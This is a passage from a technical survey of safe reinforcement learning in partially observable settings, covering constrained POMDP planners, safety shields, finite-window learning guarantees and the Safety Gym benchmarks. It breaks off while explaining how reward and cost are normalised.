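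Without a cost budget, the planner can discard a plan if, at every belief, some other plan earns more reward. The wet-floor robot's detour earns less than crossing whatever the robot believes, so an ordinary planner would discard it. A constrained planner has to keep it because it has a lower cost. Isom and colleagues therefore calculate both reward and cost for each plan. Keeping more plans makes planning harder, and the number of possible plans is already large. With four actions and two observations, there are 4³¹ possible five-step plans, which is more than 10¹⁸.

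Point-based methods improve plans only at a finite sample of beliefs. Suppose the planner has 100 short plans, four actions and ten observations. An exact update may have to consider 4 × 100¹⁰ combinations. At a single belief, an unconstrained planner can pick the best short plan separately for each action and observation, which takes about 4,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues adapted this approach to constrained POMDPs in 2011. Their planner also tracks how much cost is still allowed, because the best plan for a belief may exceed that amount.

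Other planners go back to the linear program but include only sampled beliefs. Poupart and colleagues introduced one such planner, constrained approximate linear programming (CALP), in 2015. When an action leads to a belief outside the sample, CALP replaces that belief with a weighted average of sampled beliefs. Lee, Jang and colleagues report in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* that CALP performs much better than Kim's method.

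### Tree search with a price on cost

All of these methods work out a policy in advance. An online planner works out only the next action, starting from the current history, and plans again after the next observation. It can ignore most histories because they can no longer happen.

POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, is a widely used online planner for ordinary POMDPs. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states and, as *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) explains, gradually builds a tree of possible future histories. Lee, Kim and colleagues added a cost limit in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018). Their planner, CC-POMCP, needs only a simulator that returns an observation, reward and cost for each action, rather than a table of probabilities.

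1. Draw a possible current state from the samples.
2. Simulate actions from that state. At each history h in the tree, choose the action a with the highest score, Q_r(h, a) − λ Q_c(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) / N(h, a)).
3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add it and follow a simple default policy to get a first estimate of its future reward and cost.
4. Go back along the path and update the average rewards Q_r, the average costs Q_c and the visit counts N.
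5. Raise λ if the expected cost of the best action at the start of the tree exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

The last term of the score is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant κ sets the size of this bonus, which the planner drops when choosing a real action.

For the wet-floor robot with a broken sensor, λ should settle near 2, the penalty at which crossing and the detour are equally good. The planner then solves a small linear program to mix the two actions, which gives the same 0.4 probability of crossing as before.

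A search that stops early may not have found the right λ. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, warn that CC-POMCP is guaranteed to stay within the budget only in the limit of unlimited search. A robot that has to act within a second therefore doesn't have this guarantee.

Using the same λ throughout the tree can also keep the search from finding the best plan. Stocco and colleagues give an example in which that plan needs a different trade-off at the second step than at the first. With a high λ, the search explores only a cautious plan with little reward, and with a low λ, it explores a plan that exceeds the budget. In their tiger problem, λ settled at a low value, so the agent often opened a door at once instead of listening for the tiger. They therefore gave each history its own λ, but each λ then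 has to converge separately, which can take longer.

Some planners limit other measures of cost. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a 2025 planner that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, but that planner is for agents that can see the state.

### Continuous and large problems

If a sensor returns a real number, two simulations will almost never produce the same observation, so a search tree can grow very wide without growing deeper. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, planners usually deal with this by progressive widening. They add a new branch only while the number of branches is at most k Nᵅ, where N is the number of visits and k and α are settings. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, a history visited 100 times can have about 20 branches.

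Widening alone leaves each observation with a single sampled state, so the planner behaves as if one observation revealed the state exactly. Jamgochian and colleagues compared this version, CPOMCP-DPW, with two planners that keep several samples per branch. CPOMCPOW collects weighted samples as the search revisits an observation, and CPFT-DPW updates a set of samples at each step.

In the LightDark task, an agent on a line has to stop near position 0 without knowing exactly where it is. It starts near position 2, in the dark, and can locate itself more accurately in the light at position 10. A cliff lies beyond position 12, and each step there has a cost of 1. The agent can move 1, 5 or 10 units at a time. A single move of 10 would take it to the light, but about half the time it would end up beyond position 12. In one of the other two tasks, an agent intercepts a moving target while limiting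 its use of a good but costly sensor. In the other, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground without letting any leak.

| Planner | LightDark reward | LightDark cost (budget 0.1) | Interception reward | Interception cost (budget 2.5) | Carbon reward | Carbon cost (budget 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 17.1 | 0.090 | 24.5 | 1.57 | 3.93 | 0.001 |
| CPFT-DPW | 51.9 | 0.044 | −0.6 | 1.05 | 4.19 | 0.001 |
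| CPOMCP-DPW | −6.5 | 0.000 | 12.5 | 1.71 | 3.17 | 0.001 |

The figures are averages over 100, 50 and 10 simulations respectively. No planner was best at everything. The simple version probably did poorly in LightDark because it plans as if one observation will reveal its position, so its plans gain little from going to the light. Jamgochian and colleagues call their constraints hard, but the average leak of 0.001 still exceeds the budget of zero. In LightDark, CPOMCPOW also earned more reward for its level of cost than a similar planner with a fixed penalty, whichever penalty they tried.

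Jamgochian and colleagues also noticed that a search can overestimate danger, because it tries bad actions as well as good ones and the average cost at each history includes both. A first move of 5 units in LightDark can be followed by safe moves, so its true future cost is zero, but the search estimated 0.32, more than three times the budget. They therefore added an option to pass back only the lowest cost among the available actions. This reduced the estimate to zero. It also reduced the estimate for the risky 10-unit move from 1.15 to 0.29, because the estimate is now based on always taking the safest action later, even if another earns more reward.

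Stocco and colleagues found that separate weights for each history also helped in LightDark, reducing the share of runs that went over budget from 10% to 2% with little change in reward. The agent chose the 5-unit first move in 82% of runs, up from 65%.

### Unknown dynamics as something to hold beliefs about

A planner can be useful even if the designer doesn't know all the transition probabilities. Bayesian reinforcement learning, like the epistemic POMDP, treats the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state, and the agent updates its prior over them after every move.

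The agent updates its transition probabilities by counting. Suppose it doesn't know how often its wheels slip, and starts as if it had already seen one slip and one successful move. After two real slips and eight successes, its estimate of the slip probability is 3/12, or 0.25. The same arithmetic gave 1/7 for the robot that had seen five dry halls.

Lee, Jang and colleagues apply a cost budget to this problem. Costs incurred while the agent is learning count towards the budget, so the plan explores less where mistakes have high costs. The budget again holds only on average over the prior.

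The CBRL-ALP algorithm solves the linear program over a finite sample of beliefs. A belief about unknown probabilities isn't in general a weighted average of a few others, so CALP's approximation doesn't work. Instead, planning uses a random move to one of the similar beliefs in the sample.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal near a cliff without knowing how often it would slip. Cost depended on how close the agent came to the edge. The table compares CBRL-ALP with CBEETLE, an earlier method, over 200 trials.

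| Budget | CBEETLE reward | CBEETLE cost | CBEETLE minutes | CBRL-ALP reward | CBRL-ALP cost | CBRL-ALP minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 121.2 | 91.9 | 173.8 | 166.2 | 64.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 53.0 | 44.4 | 180.0 | 160.9 | 44.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 | −104.5 | 54.6 | 206.8 | 150.2 | 26.0 | 1.5 |

Reducing the budget from 100 to 30 lowered CBRL-ALP's reward by only about 10%, because the agent could take a slightly longer route. CBEETLE did worse at every budget and exceeded the tightest one. On a simpler task with a loose budget, though, CBEETLE got a slightly higher reward than CBRL-ALP (356 compared with 340).

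These problems were small. The three tasks with finitely many states had between one and five unknown probabilities, and the agent could always see its physical state. The theoretical guarantee is also weak in practice. Lee, Jang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated best reward is at most

γ (τ (1 − γ) + C) R ε / (τ (1 − γ)³),

where R and C are the largest reward and cost per step, ε measures how far a belief can be from the nearest sampled one, and τ is how much the budget could shrink before no policy could meet it. With γ = 0.99, R = C = 1 and τ = 10, even an ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 109, which is more than the largest possible return of 100.

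### How a shield works

Under a budget, the agent can take some risk in exchange for reward. For harm that should never happen, a designer can add a shield, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. The agent can then use any learning algorithm to choose among the remaining actions.

A shield doesn't need the full belief. It keeps only the set B of states that are possible given the history, which researchers call the belief support. After action a and observation o, the new set is

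B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(o | s′) > 0 }.

This is the belief update without the probabilities. They aren't needed when the requirement is never to enter a forbidden state, because any nonzero chance of entering one violates it.

The designer then has to find the sets from which the agent can stay safe for ever.

1. Start with every set that contains no forbidden state.
2. Discard a set if every action from it could lead, after some observation, to a set that isn't on the list.
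3. Repeat until there is nothing more to discard.

The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead from one remaining set to another. Carr, Junges and colleagues avoid checking every set in turn by using a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to meet a list of logical conditions.

Their shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer be sure of reaching its goal. A shield can't make the agent go to the goal, but an agent that keeps giving every allowed action at least some minimum probability will eventually reach it, though there is no limit on how long that may take.

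Finding a safe policy is decidable, unlike finding the best policy for an endless task, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the model. A grid with 37 states has about 137 billion possible sets of states, although an agent can usually reach only a small fraction of them.

### A grid with one trap

Suppose a robot is in one of the two top squares of a two-by-two grid and doesn't know which. The bottom left square is the exit and the bottom right is a trap. The robot can sense only whether it is at the exit, in the trap or neither. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Moving down is the best action from the top left but fatal from the top right.

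| Where the robot may be | Down | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left or top right | blocked | allowed, leads to top left | allowed, leads to top right | allowed, changes nothing |
| Top left only | allowed, leads to the exit | allowed, changes nothing | allowed, leads to top right | allowed, changes nothing |
| Top right only | blocked | allowed, leads to top left | allowed, changes nothing | allowed, changes nothing |

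At first the shield blocks "down", even if the robot assigns a 99% probability to being in the top left. If the robot moves left, it must then be in the top left, whichever square it started from, so the shield allows "down" even though the sensor has provided no new information.

An agent that only maximises reward may take the risk instead. Carr, Junges and colleagues describe one such agent in a larger maze of this kind. The agent could not tell which of two columns it was in. It estimated that moving south was worth 784 and moving west 733, because south was much better in one of the columns. It moved south two steps in a row and hit an obstacle, which carried a penalty of 1,000.

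### Experiments with shields

Carr, Junges and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks, with models of 37 to 5,976 states. One task was a maze. In the others, an agent had to reach a goal without running out of fuel, slip past patrolling robots, escape from a faster robot, intercept another robot before it got away, or collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and just under 3 minutes. The researchers tried five learning algorithms, including PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with recurrent memory.

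The table gives the violations for REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that learns from whole episodes. The counts are averages over the six tasks for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
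| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The theory predicts these zeros, since the shields came from correct models of the simulated tasks. It is more surprising that phasing out the shield worked so well. While the shield applied only some of the time, the agent could learn from the penalties for unsafe actions. An agent whose shield was removed all at once had never needed to avoid those actions itself.

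Shields also helped agents earn more reward. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. This gives a learning algorithm many more successes to learn from. Without a shield, the agent facing patrols learned to hide in a corner for a reward of −100, although the best possible reward was 991. Telling an agent which actions the shield would allow worked less well than enforcing the shield.

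Shielding helped little when the agent had to escape from a faster robot. The shield mostly blocked actions with a tiny chance of collision, and an agent acting at random reached the exit only 8% of the time with the shield, compared with 1% without. In the fuel task with very short episodes, an unshielded agent could do better than a shielded one. The unshielded agent risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent kept going back to recharge and ran out of time. The unshielded agents had penalties in their rewards but no cost budget, so the experiments don't show how a shield compares with a Lagrange multiplier.

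Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, combined a shield with POMCP for agents that must not run out of a resource such as battery charge. A budget on expected consumption can't guarantee this, because a single trip may use more than the average. For each set of possible states and each action, their shield stores the lowest charge at which the action is safe. This avoids treating every charge level as a separate state, which would make the model much larger. If each move uses one unit and the robot may be three or five moves from a charger, it needs at least five units, however unlikely the longer distance is. POMCP then searches the allowed actions for the lowest-cost route to the goal. The method assumes that the agent can measure its charge, or at least knows how wrong the measurement could be.

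### Building a shield from parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split larger problems into manageable parts. In a maze, each quarter of the grid gets its own model. Each model also includes the squares that the agent could enter next in a neighbouring quarter, but treats them as end points because another model covers what happens next. In a quarter without the exit, the agent's goal is to reach a neighbouring quarter that leads to it.

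The designer computes a shield for each part of the state space, possibly in parallel. If the agent may be in either of two parts, it can take only actions that both shields allow. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that this keeps the agent out of forbidden states, provided that the parts together cover every state and every possible starting position.

| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for shields by parts |
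|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | over 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Escape, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Interception, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of states. The maze with 257 states took over four times as long as the escape task with 10,368, probably because almost all of the maze's squares look the same to the agent, so the set of states it could be in can be large and varied.

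The largest model for which Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu computed a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest they handled in parts had 49,235, about five times as many. These sizes support a smaller improvement than the two orders of magnitude they claim. They also handled a 16 × 16 escape task whose full model was too large to build within the time limit, so its size is unknown.

Agents with the combined shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75% of episodes during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent reached it in 95% of episodes. The violation counts without a shield are identical to those in the earlier study, even though the new study has four tasks instead of six, so they may not be new measurements. The researchers chose every split by hand, and suggest that software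 could instead look for parts of the model with few connections between them.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantee depends on the model being accurate. Suppose that in the two-by-two grid the wheels slip in 10% of attempts to move left, leaving the robot where it is, and the designer's model omits this. After one attempt to move left, the shield treats the robot as certain to be in the top left and allows it to move down. If the robot was equally likely to start in either square, it falls into the trap in 5% of episodes, although the probability under the model is zero.

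Carr, Junges and colleagues argue that a shield needs much less than a complete model. The designer has to list the transitions that can happen, but doesn't need their probabilities or the rewards. In a grid world, for example, the designer must know that a move left can fail, but not how often. If the only requirement is to avoid forbidden states, the list may include transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because the shield might otherwise rely on a route that doesn't exist.

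A longer list makes the shield block more actions, sometimes so many that it becomes useless. Once the model includes slipping, the robot can never rule out being in the top right, however often it moves left. The shield therefore always blocks "down", and the robot never reaches the exit.

The model also has to be right about which observations are possible in each state, since one wrong reading can remove the true state from the set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) attempts to build shields for agents with imperfect perception. In the grid, a suitable sensor can solve the problem even if it is imperfect. If the robot has a bumper that detects the left wall, it can keep moving left until it feels a bump, and then safely go down. The bumper may miss the wall nine times out of ten, because the robot can try again, but the bumper must never report a wall that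 isn't there.

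## What has been proved about learning without a model

Without a model, an agent must learn from its own episodes how the environment behaves. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length, however much computing power it has. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove this in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, using a problem that works like a combination lock.

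Each episode has H steps, and the agent chooses one of K actions at each. Only one sequence of H actions is correct. The hidden state is "good" until the agent's first mistake and "bad" for the rest of the episode. The observation shows only the step number, so the agent can't tell whether it has already made a mistake. After the last action, it receives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 + ε for the correct sequence and 1/2 for any other.

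The agent in effect faces K^H slot machines, one of which pays slightly more than the rest, and it learns nothing about the others by playing one. Finding the right one takes on the order of K^H/ε² episodes. With four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the proof implies that any algorithm limited to about 1.4 million episodes fails at least a third of the time on at least one lock. With twenty steps, the figure is 1.5 trillion. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) adapts the same lock to bound the reward an agent loses while learning.

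The best policy for the lock needs no memory, since each step number has one right action. The lock is hard to learn because the agent gets no feedback along the way. Finding a safe policy can take just as many episodes. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and every action sequence has an expected cost of 0.5 except one, which has 0.4. The agent must then find that one sequence to meet the budget.

### Assumptions that rule out the lock

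Any useful guarantee has to exclude problems like this one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the best achievable reward depends only on the current observation and action, that the learner's list of candidate value functions includes the right one, and that transitions are deterministic. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with H. But these assumptions remove most of what makes a POMDP difficult, and they don't suit a robot that has to remember two sensor readings.

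Another approach is to assume that observations eventually reveal the state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) studies problems in which m steps of observations are enough. The number of episodes must still grow in proportion to A^(m−1), where A is the number of actions, because the lock fits inside those m steps. With four actions, that factor is 16 for m = 3 and 262,144 for m = 10. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) makes such problems harder by placing a lock behind a tree of fully visible states, so the learner also has to find the right branch.

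Zaccaria and colleagues assume instead that old information stops mattering. They say their theorem is the first to bound both lost reward and excess cost after a finite amount of learning in a constrained POMDP.

### Filter stability

Uniform filter stability requires that two agents with different histories, and therefore different beliefs, move closer in belief whenever they take the same action and receive the same observation. The distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both. After each shared step, the distance must be at most 1 − κ times what it was, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that is the same for all histories, actions and observations. With κ = 0.5, each shared step at least halves the distance, and after ten steps less than a thousandth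 of it remains.

Under this assumption, Zaccaria and colleagues can replace the POMDP with a constrained MDP whose states are windows of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. They define each window's rewards, costs and transitions using the belief an agent would have if the episode had started at the beginning of the window, with the starting distribution ρ. This belief differs from the true one by at most (1 − κ)^l.

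The effect on a policy's total reward or cost follows in three steps.

1. The expected reward or cost of the next action is off by at most 2(1 − κ)^l.
2. The probabilities of the next observations are off by at most 2(1 − κ)^l in total, and a wrong prediction can change the discounted future by up to γ/(1 − γ). Adding both errors gives 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step.
3. The error recurs at every later step, which divides it by 1 − γ again.

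The result is

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)².

For any policy that acts on windows, the expected reward and expected cost in the window model are each within δ(l) of their true values. The table uses κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, five possible observations and four actions. With these settings, no policy's reward or cost can exceed 10.

| Window length l | Error bound δ(l) | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|
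| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 16 million |
| 8 | 0.78 | 130 billion |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5 × 10¹³ |

At l = 4 the bound exceeds the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. Each step added to the window halves the error but multiplies the number of possible windows by 20, and the algorithm stores and updates a separate entry for every window and action. With slower forgetting (κ = 0.1), reducing the error to 0.2 requires a window of 66 steps, and there are more than 10⁸⁶ possible windows of that length.

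### Why the budget has to shrink

An error in the model reduces the agent's reward, and in a constrained problem it also changes which policies count as safe. Suppose rain is coming in, so 30% of floors are wet at the start of an episode but 50% are wet one step later, when the robot has to choose. The robot's window holds only the latest reading, and the sensor is right 80% of the time, as before. After a "dry" reading, the true probability of a wet floor is 0.2, but the window model gives 0.097 because it treats every window as the start of an episode. A robot that crosses only after "dry" therefore has a true expected cost of 0.10, but a cost of 0.048 in the model. If the budget is 0.08, this policy meets it in the model but actually exceeds it.

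Zaccaria and colleagues' remedy is to train with the smaller budget d − δ(l). Since the model is wrong by at most δ(l), every policy that meets the smaller budget in the model also meets d in reality. With the numbers in the table, this is impossible at l = 5, because their experiment's budget of 0.692 would become negative. At l = 10, it shrinks to 0.50.

The smaller budget may exclude the best policy, and the loss depends on how much room there is below the original budget. Suppose that some policy has an expected cost of d − ξ. The method needs ξ to exceed 2δ(l), so that at least one policy stays strictly within the smaller budget in the model. The best reward in the window model then falls short of the best true reward by at most

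δ(l) + 2δ(l) / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ(l))).

If ξ is 0.5, the bound is about 36 at l = 10, which again guarantees nothing, although δ(l) is only 0.2. The bound falls to 0.26 at l = 15, where there are 1.6 × 10²⁰ windows.

### Training the policy and the multiplier

The algorithm starts with the Lagrange multiplier λ at zero and a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. It then repeats four steps.

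1. Estimate the policy's expected cost, and the value of each action in each window, counting the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. In each window, multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is its estimated value and η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Adjust λ in proportion to the gap between the estimated cost and the budget.
4. If λ has left the range from zero to a fixed maximum, move it back to the nearest end.

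With η = 0.053, an action worth 1 more than another gains about 5% on it in each round.

Zaccaria and colleagues assume that the agent makes its estimates with an "estimation oracle", which can be any procedure whose expected error is at most δ_est for every window and action. One possibility is temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for each window using the estimate for the next. The episodes come from the real environment, where the next observation depends on the whole history, but the agent is estimating values for the window model. This mismatch adds to the error, but it shrinks as the window gets longer.

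The theorem bounds both lost reward and excess cost by a sum of three errors. Each extra step of memory multiplies the window error by 1 − κ. The estimation error is proportional to δ_est. The optimisation error, which comes from stopping after K rounds, is proportional to 1/√K.

The optimisation error alone can be large. With γ = 0.9, four actions, a budget of about 0.69, ξ = 0.5 and a window of 15, the full formula bounds the excess cost after 10,000 rounds at 3.6, about five times the budget, even with perfect estimates. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 13 million rounds.

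### Average policies and last policies

Both bounds apply to the average over all K policies the algorithm produces. They don't limit the cost of any single policy, including the last one, which a designer would normally keep. They also don't make training safe, since the algorithm begins with random actions and no penalty on cost. Zaccaria and colleagues name guarantees for the last policy, with safe exploration, as a goal for future work.

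A designer can still get a policy that the theorem covers by saving all K policies and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average that the theorem bounds. But the mixture includes the early policies, and an episode that draws one of them may be much more dangerous than the rest.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes the estimates take. In an appendix, Zaccaria and colleagues calculate that for a fixed window the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the part of the error that more data can remove. Halving that part takes about 16 times as much data. The calculation assumes that every policy in the sequence keeps visiting all the relevant windows and actions often enough. Their update rule doesn't ensure this, because it can make an action so unlikely that the agent hardly ever tries it again, and they don't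 establish when the assumption holds. So the result guarantees learning only if a good enough source of estimates exists.

### The grid experiment

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge. Once it reaches a goal on the opposite side, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step. Each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1. The agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. It observes one of five labels instead of its position: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. The label is correct 90% of the time and random otherwise.

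In the main experiment, the algorithm calculated exact values in the window model, so the agent didn't learn from experience. Zaccaria and colleagues did this to separate the effects of memory and training length from estimation error. They left the budget at 0.692 instead of tightening it because they didn't know κ. The table gives averages over all 10,000 policies, measured in the true environment.

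| Window length l | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost above the budget, trained without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

Longer memory increased the reward and reduced the cost, but even with the longest window, the average cost was 0.93, 34% over the budget. A planner that knew the model and tracked the full belief earned 3.43 at a cost of 0.68. With full sight of the grid, the best policy earns 4.16 at a cost of 0.69, so hiding the position reduces the reward by about 18%.

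Some of the excess cost comes from the choice of step sizes. The theorem prescribes a much larger multiplier step size than the one in the main experiment, and a policy step size that is 380 to 3,000 times smaller for 1,000 rounds. With the prescribed values, the excess cost fell further, but the reward rose much more slowly. With a window of 3, Zaccaria and colleagues also tried budgets down to 0.336, and the smaller ones reduced both cost and reward, as expected.

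A further test replaced the exact values with estimates from sampled episodes, which is closer to real learning. The agent collected 64 episodes of 100 steps in every round, plus 2,000 more at the start, and kept its table of estimates from one round to the next. Over 10,000 rounds, it took about 64 million steps in a grid with 49 cells. Both reward and cost were generally worse than with exact values. Zaccaria and colleagues present the test as illustrating the effect of estimation error, and don't claim that it confirms their calculation of how much data the method needs.

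The grid doesn't satisfy the one-step version of filter stability either. At the start of an episode, the agent knows exactly where it is. After a long run of "goal" labels, it is almost certain that it is at the goal. If it then makes the same move and sees the same label in both cases, its belief stays near the start in the first case and at the goal in the second. The distance between the two beliefs therefore stays close to 1, and no κ above zero works. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition, in which the beliefs only have to move closer over several steps. The grid may meet that condition, but without a value of κ the experiment can't test the size of the bound.

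### Finite windows without a cost budget

The constrained theorem builds on recent work on ordinary POMDPs, where the guarantees are more developed. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant proved in 2025 that an agent can learn a near-optimal window policy in finite time. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) explain in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* that this result implies the data required grows as 1/ε⁴ for a fixed window, where ε is the error. Their method reduces this to 1/ε², the same rate as for a fully observable MDP. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times.

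Their agent acts at random for one long run, counts how often each window follows each other window, and then plans with the estimated probabilities. Acting at random guarantees that the agent sees every window, which solves the coverage problem that Zaccaria and colleagues leave open. However, it would be a poor way to collect data where mistakes do real harm, and the method has no cost budget.

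The improved rate applies only if the window length stays fixed. Higher accuracy eventually needs a longer window, which raises the exponent. Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method on a small problem with two hidden states, where the agent can probe for the state or bet on it. The learned policies approached the best possible value for each window length from 1 to 5. But their constants for this problem guarantee a forgetting rate of only 0.0025 per step, so halving the error would take 277 steps. At that rate, the exponent in their general formula is about 3,800 instead of 2, so the bound is too loose to explain why the method works on this problem.

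Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, replace the table of windows with a neural network. They need a weaker form of filter stability, in which two histories ending in the same window only have to lead to similar beliefs. They prove that the total reward lost over N steps grows as N^(5/6), apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per step therefore shrinks, but halving it takes 64 times as many steps.

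This theorem relies on random resets. At each step, the training procedure sends the agent back to a new starting state with probability 1 − γ and clears its history. The resets guarantee that the training data soon stop depending on where a run began, which earlier proofs often had to assume. The simplified version of the result also requires a network width of at least N², where N is the number of training steps, so a million steps would require a trillion units per layer. Huang and colleagues ran their experiment in a maze with 11 hidden states, where remembering two steps worked almost as well as remembering four.

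### When the hidden instance never changes

Filter stability requires the past to lose its influence on the belief. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), which applies finite windows to several agents at once, gives the conditions that the transitions mix the states sufficiently and that the observations are sufficiently noisy. When the floor changes at random every few steps, for example, an old reading soon becomes useless. Noisy observations keep any single reading from having a lasting effect on the belief.

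An environment instance that stays fixed for the whole episode breaks the first condition. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that every state can lead to every other state with some minimum probability, and note that reaching it within several steps would be enough. When the instance is part of the state, the probability of moving to another instance is zero over any number of steps.

For example, suppose that one wet-floor robot believes its floor is wet with probability 0.097 and another with probability 0.3. If both then read "wet", their beliefs rise to 0.3 and 0.632, and the distance between them grows from 0.20 to 0.33. Or suppose that one robot has had ten "dry" readings and another ten "wet" ones, and both then read "dry" and "wet". If they use a window of only the last two readings, both have a belief of 0.3, although the first robot should be almost certain that its floor is dry and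 the second that its floor is wet.

A finite window can still work well on average if informative observations keep arriving. Ten "dry" readings on a wet floor are very rare. The majority of 5 readings is right 94% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 99% of the time, so a robot that remembers the last 11 readings loses little by forgetting the rest. Other researchers have derived filter stability from a condition called observability, which Huang and colleagues mention. Roughly, it requires that different beliefs lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. The robot's sensor meets this condition, since wet and dry floors produce different proportions of "wet" readings. But guarantees of this kind hold on average over observations, whereas Zaccaria and colleagues' proof requires the beliefs to move closer after every observation, however unlikely.

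Observability fails if the evidence appears only once, as with the sign at the entrance that shows which corridor is wet. A window as long as the episode would keep the sign in memory, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with the episode's length, as the number of sequences does in the combination lock. Random resets don't help, because they clear the robot's memory when they change the hall. The grid experiment doesn't test this case, because its layout never changes and only the agent's position is hidden.

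## Training experiments from camera images in simulators

The algorithm that Zaccaria and colleagues analyse stores a separate entry for every possible window of observations. This is infeasible with camera images, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers and a robot rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Agents that learn from images therefore use neural networks. No comparable theorem covers these networks, so the evidence comes from experiments, nearly all in simulators.

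### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many of these experiments use Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, or its successor. Safety Gym's three robots are a simple one called Point, a car, and a four-legged one called Doggo. The three tasks are to reach a goal, push a box to a goal, or press the right button. The robot should stay out of marked hazard areas and avoid pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. A name such as PointGoal2 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level.

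At every reset, the simulator places the robot, the goal and the obstacles at random, so each episode has a new layout. When the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere, but the rest of the layout stays the same until the episode ends. In the camera version, the robot sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember where a hazard was after turning away from it.

An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, and a step in a hazard typically has a cost of 1. The standard budget is an average cost of 25 per episode, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in hazards.

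Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *Safety-Gymnasium* as the successor to Safety Gym after software that Safety Gym depends on went out of support. They added robots, tasks, more realistic scenes, and cameras that also measure distance. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce excessive shaking, so scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable. In Safety-Gymnasium's code, the "step" command returns the cost separately from the reward. According to the documentation page *Safe Vision*, an agent receives images only if the task's name ends in "Vision". Otherwise it receives a list of sensor readings, so two studies of the same task may have given their agents very different information.

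### How researchers normalise reward and cost

Rewards in different tasks have different scales. Hogewind and colleagues therefore follow Ray and colleagues in dividing each result by that of PPO, trained without any cost limit:

normalised reward = agent's average reward / PPO's average reward,

normalised cost = agent's average cost / PPO's average cost.

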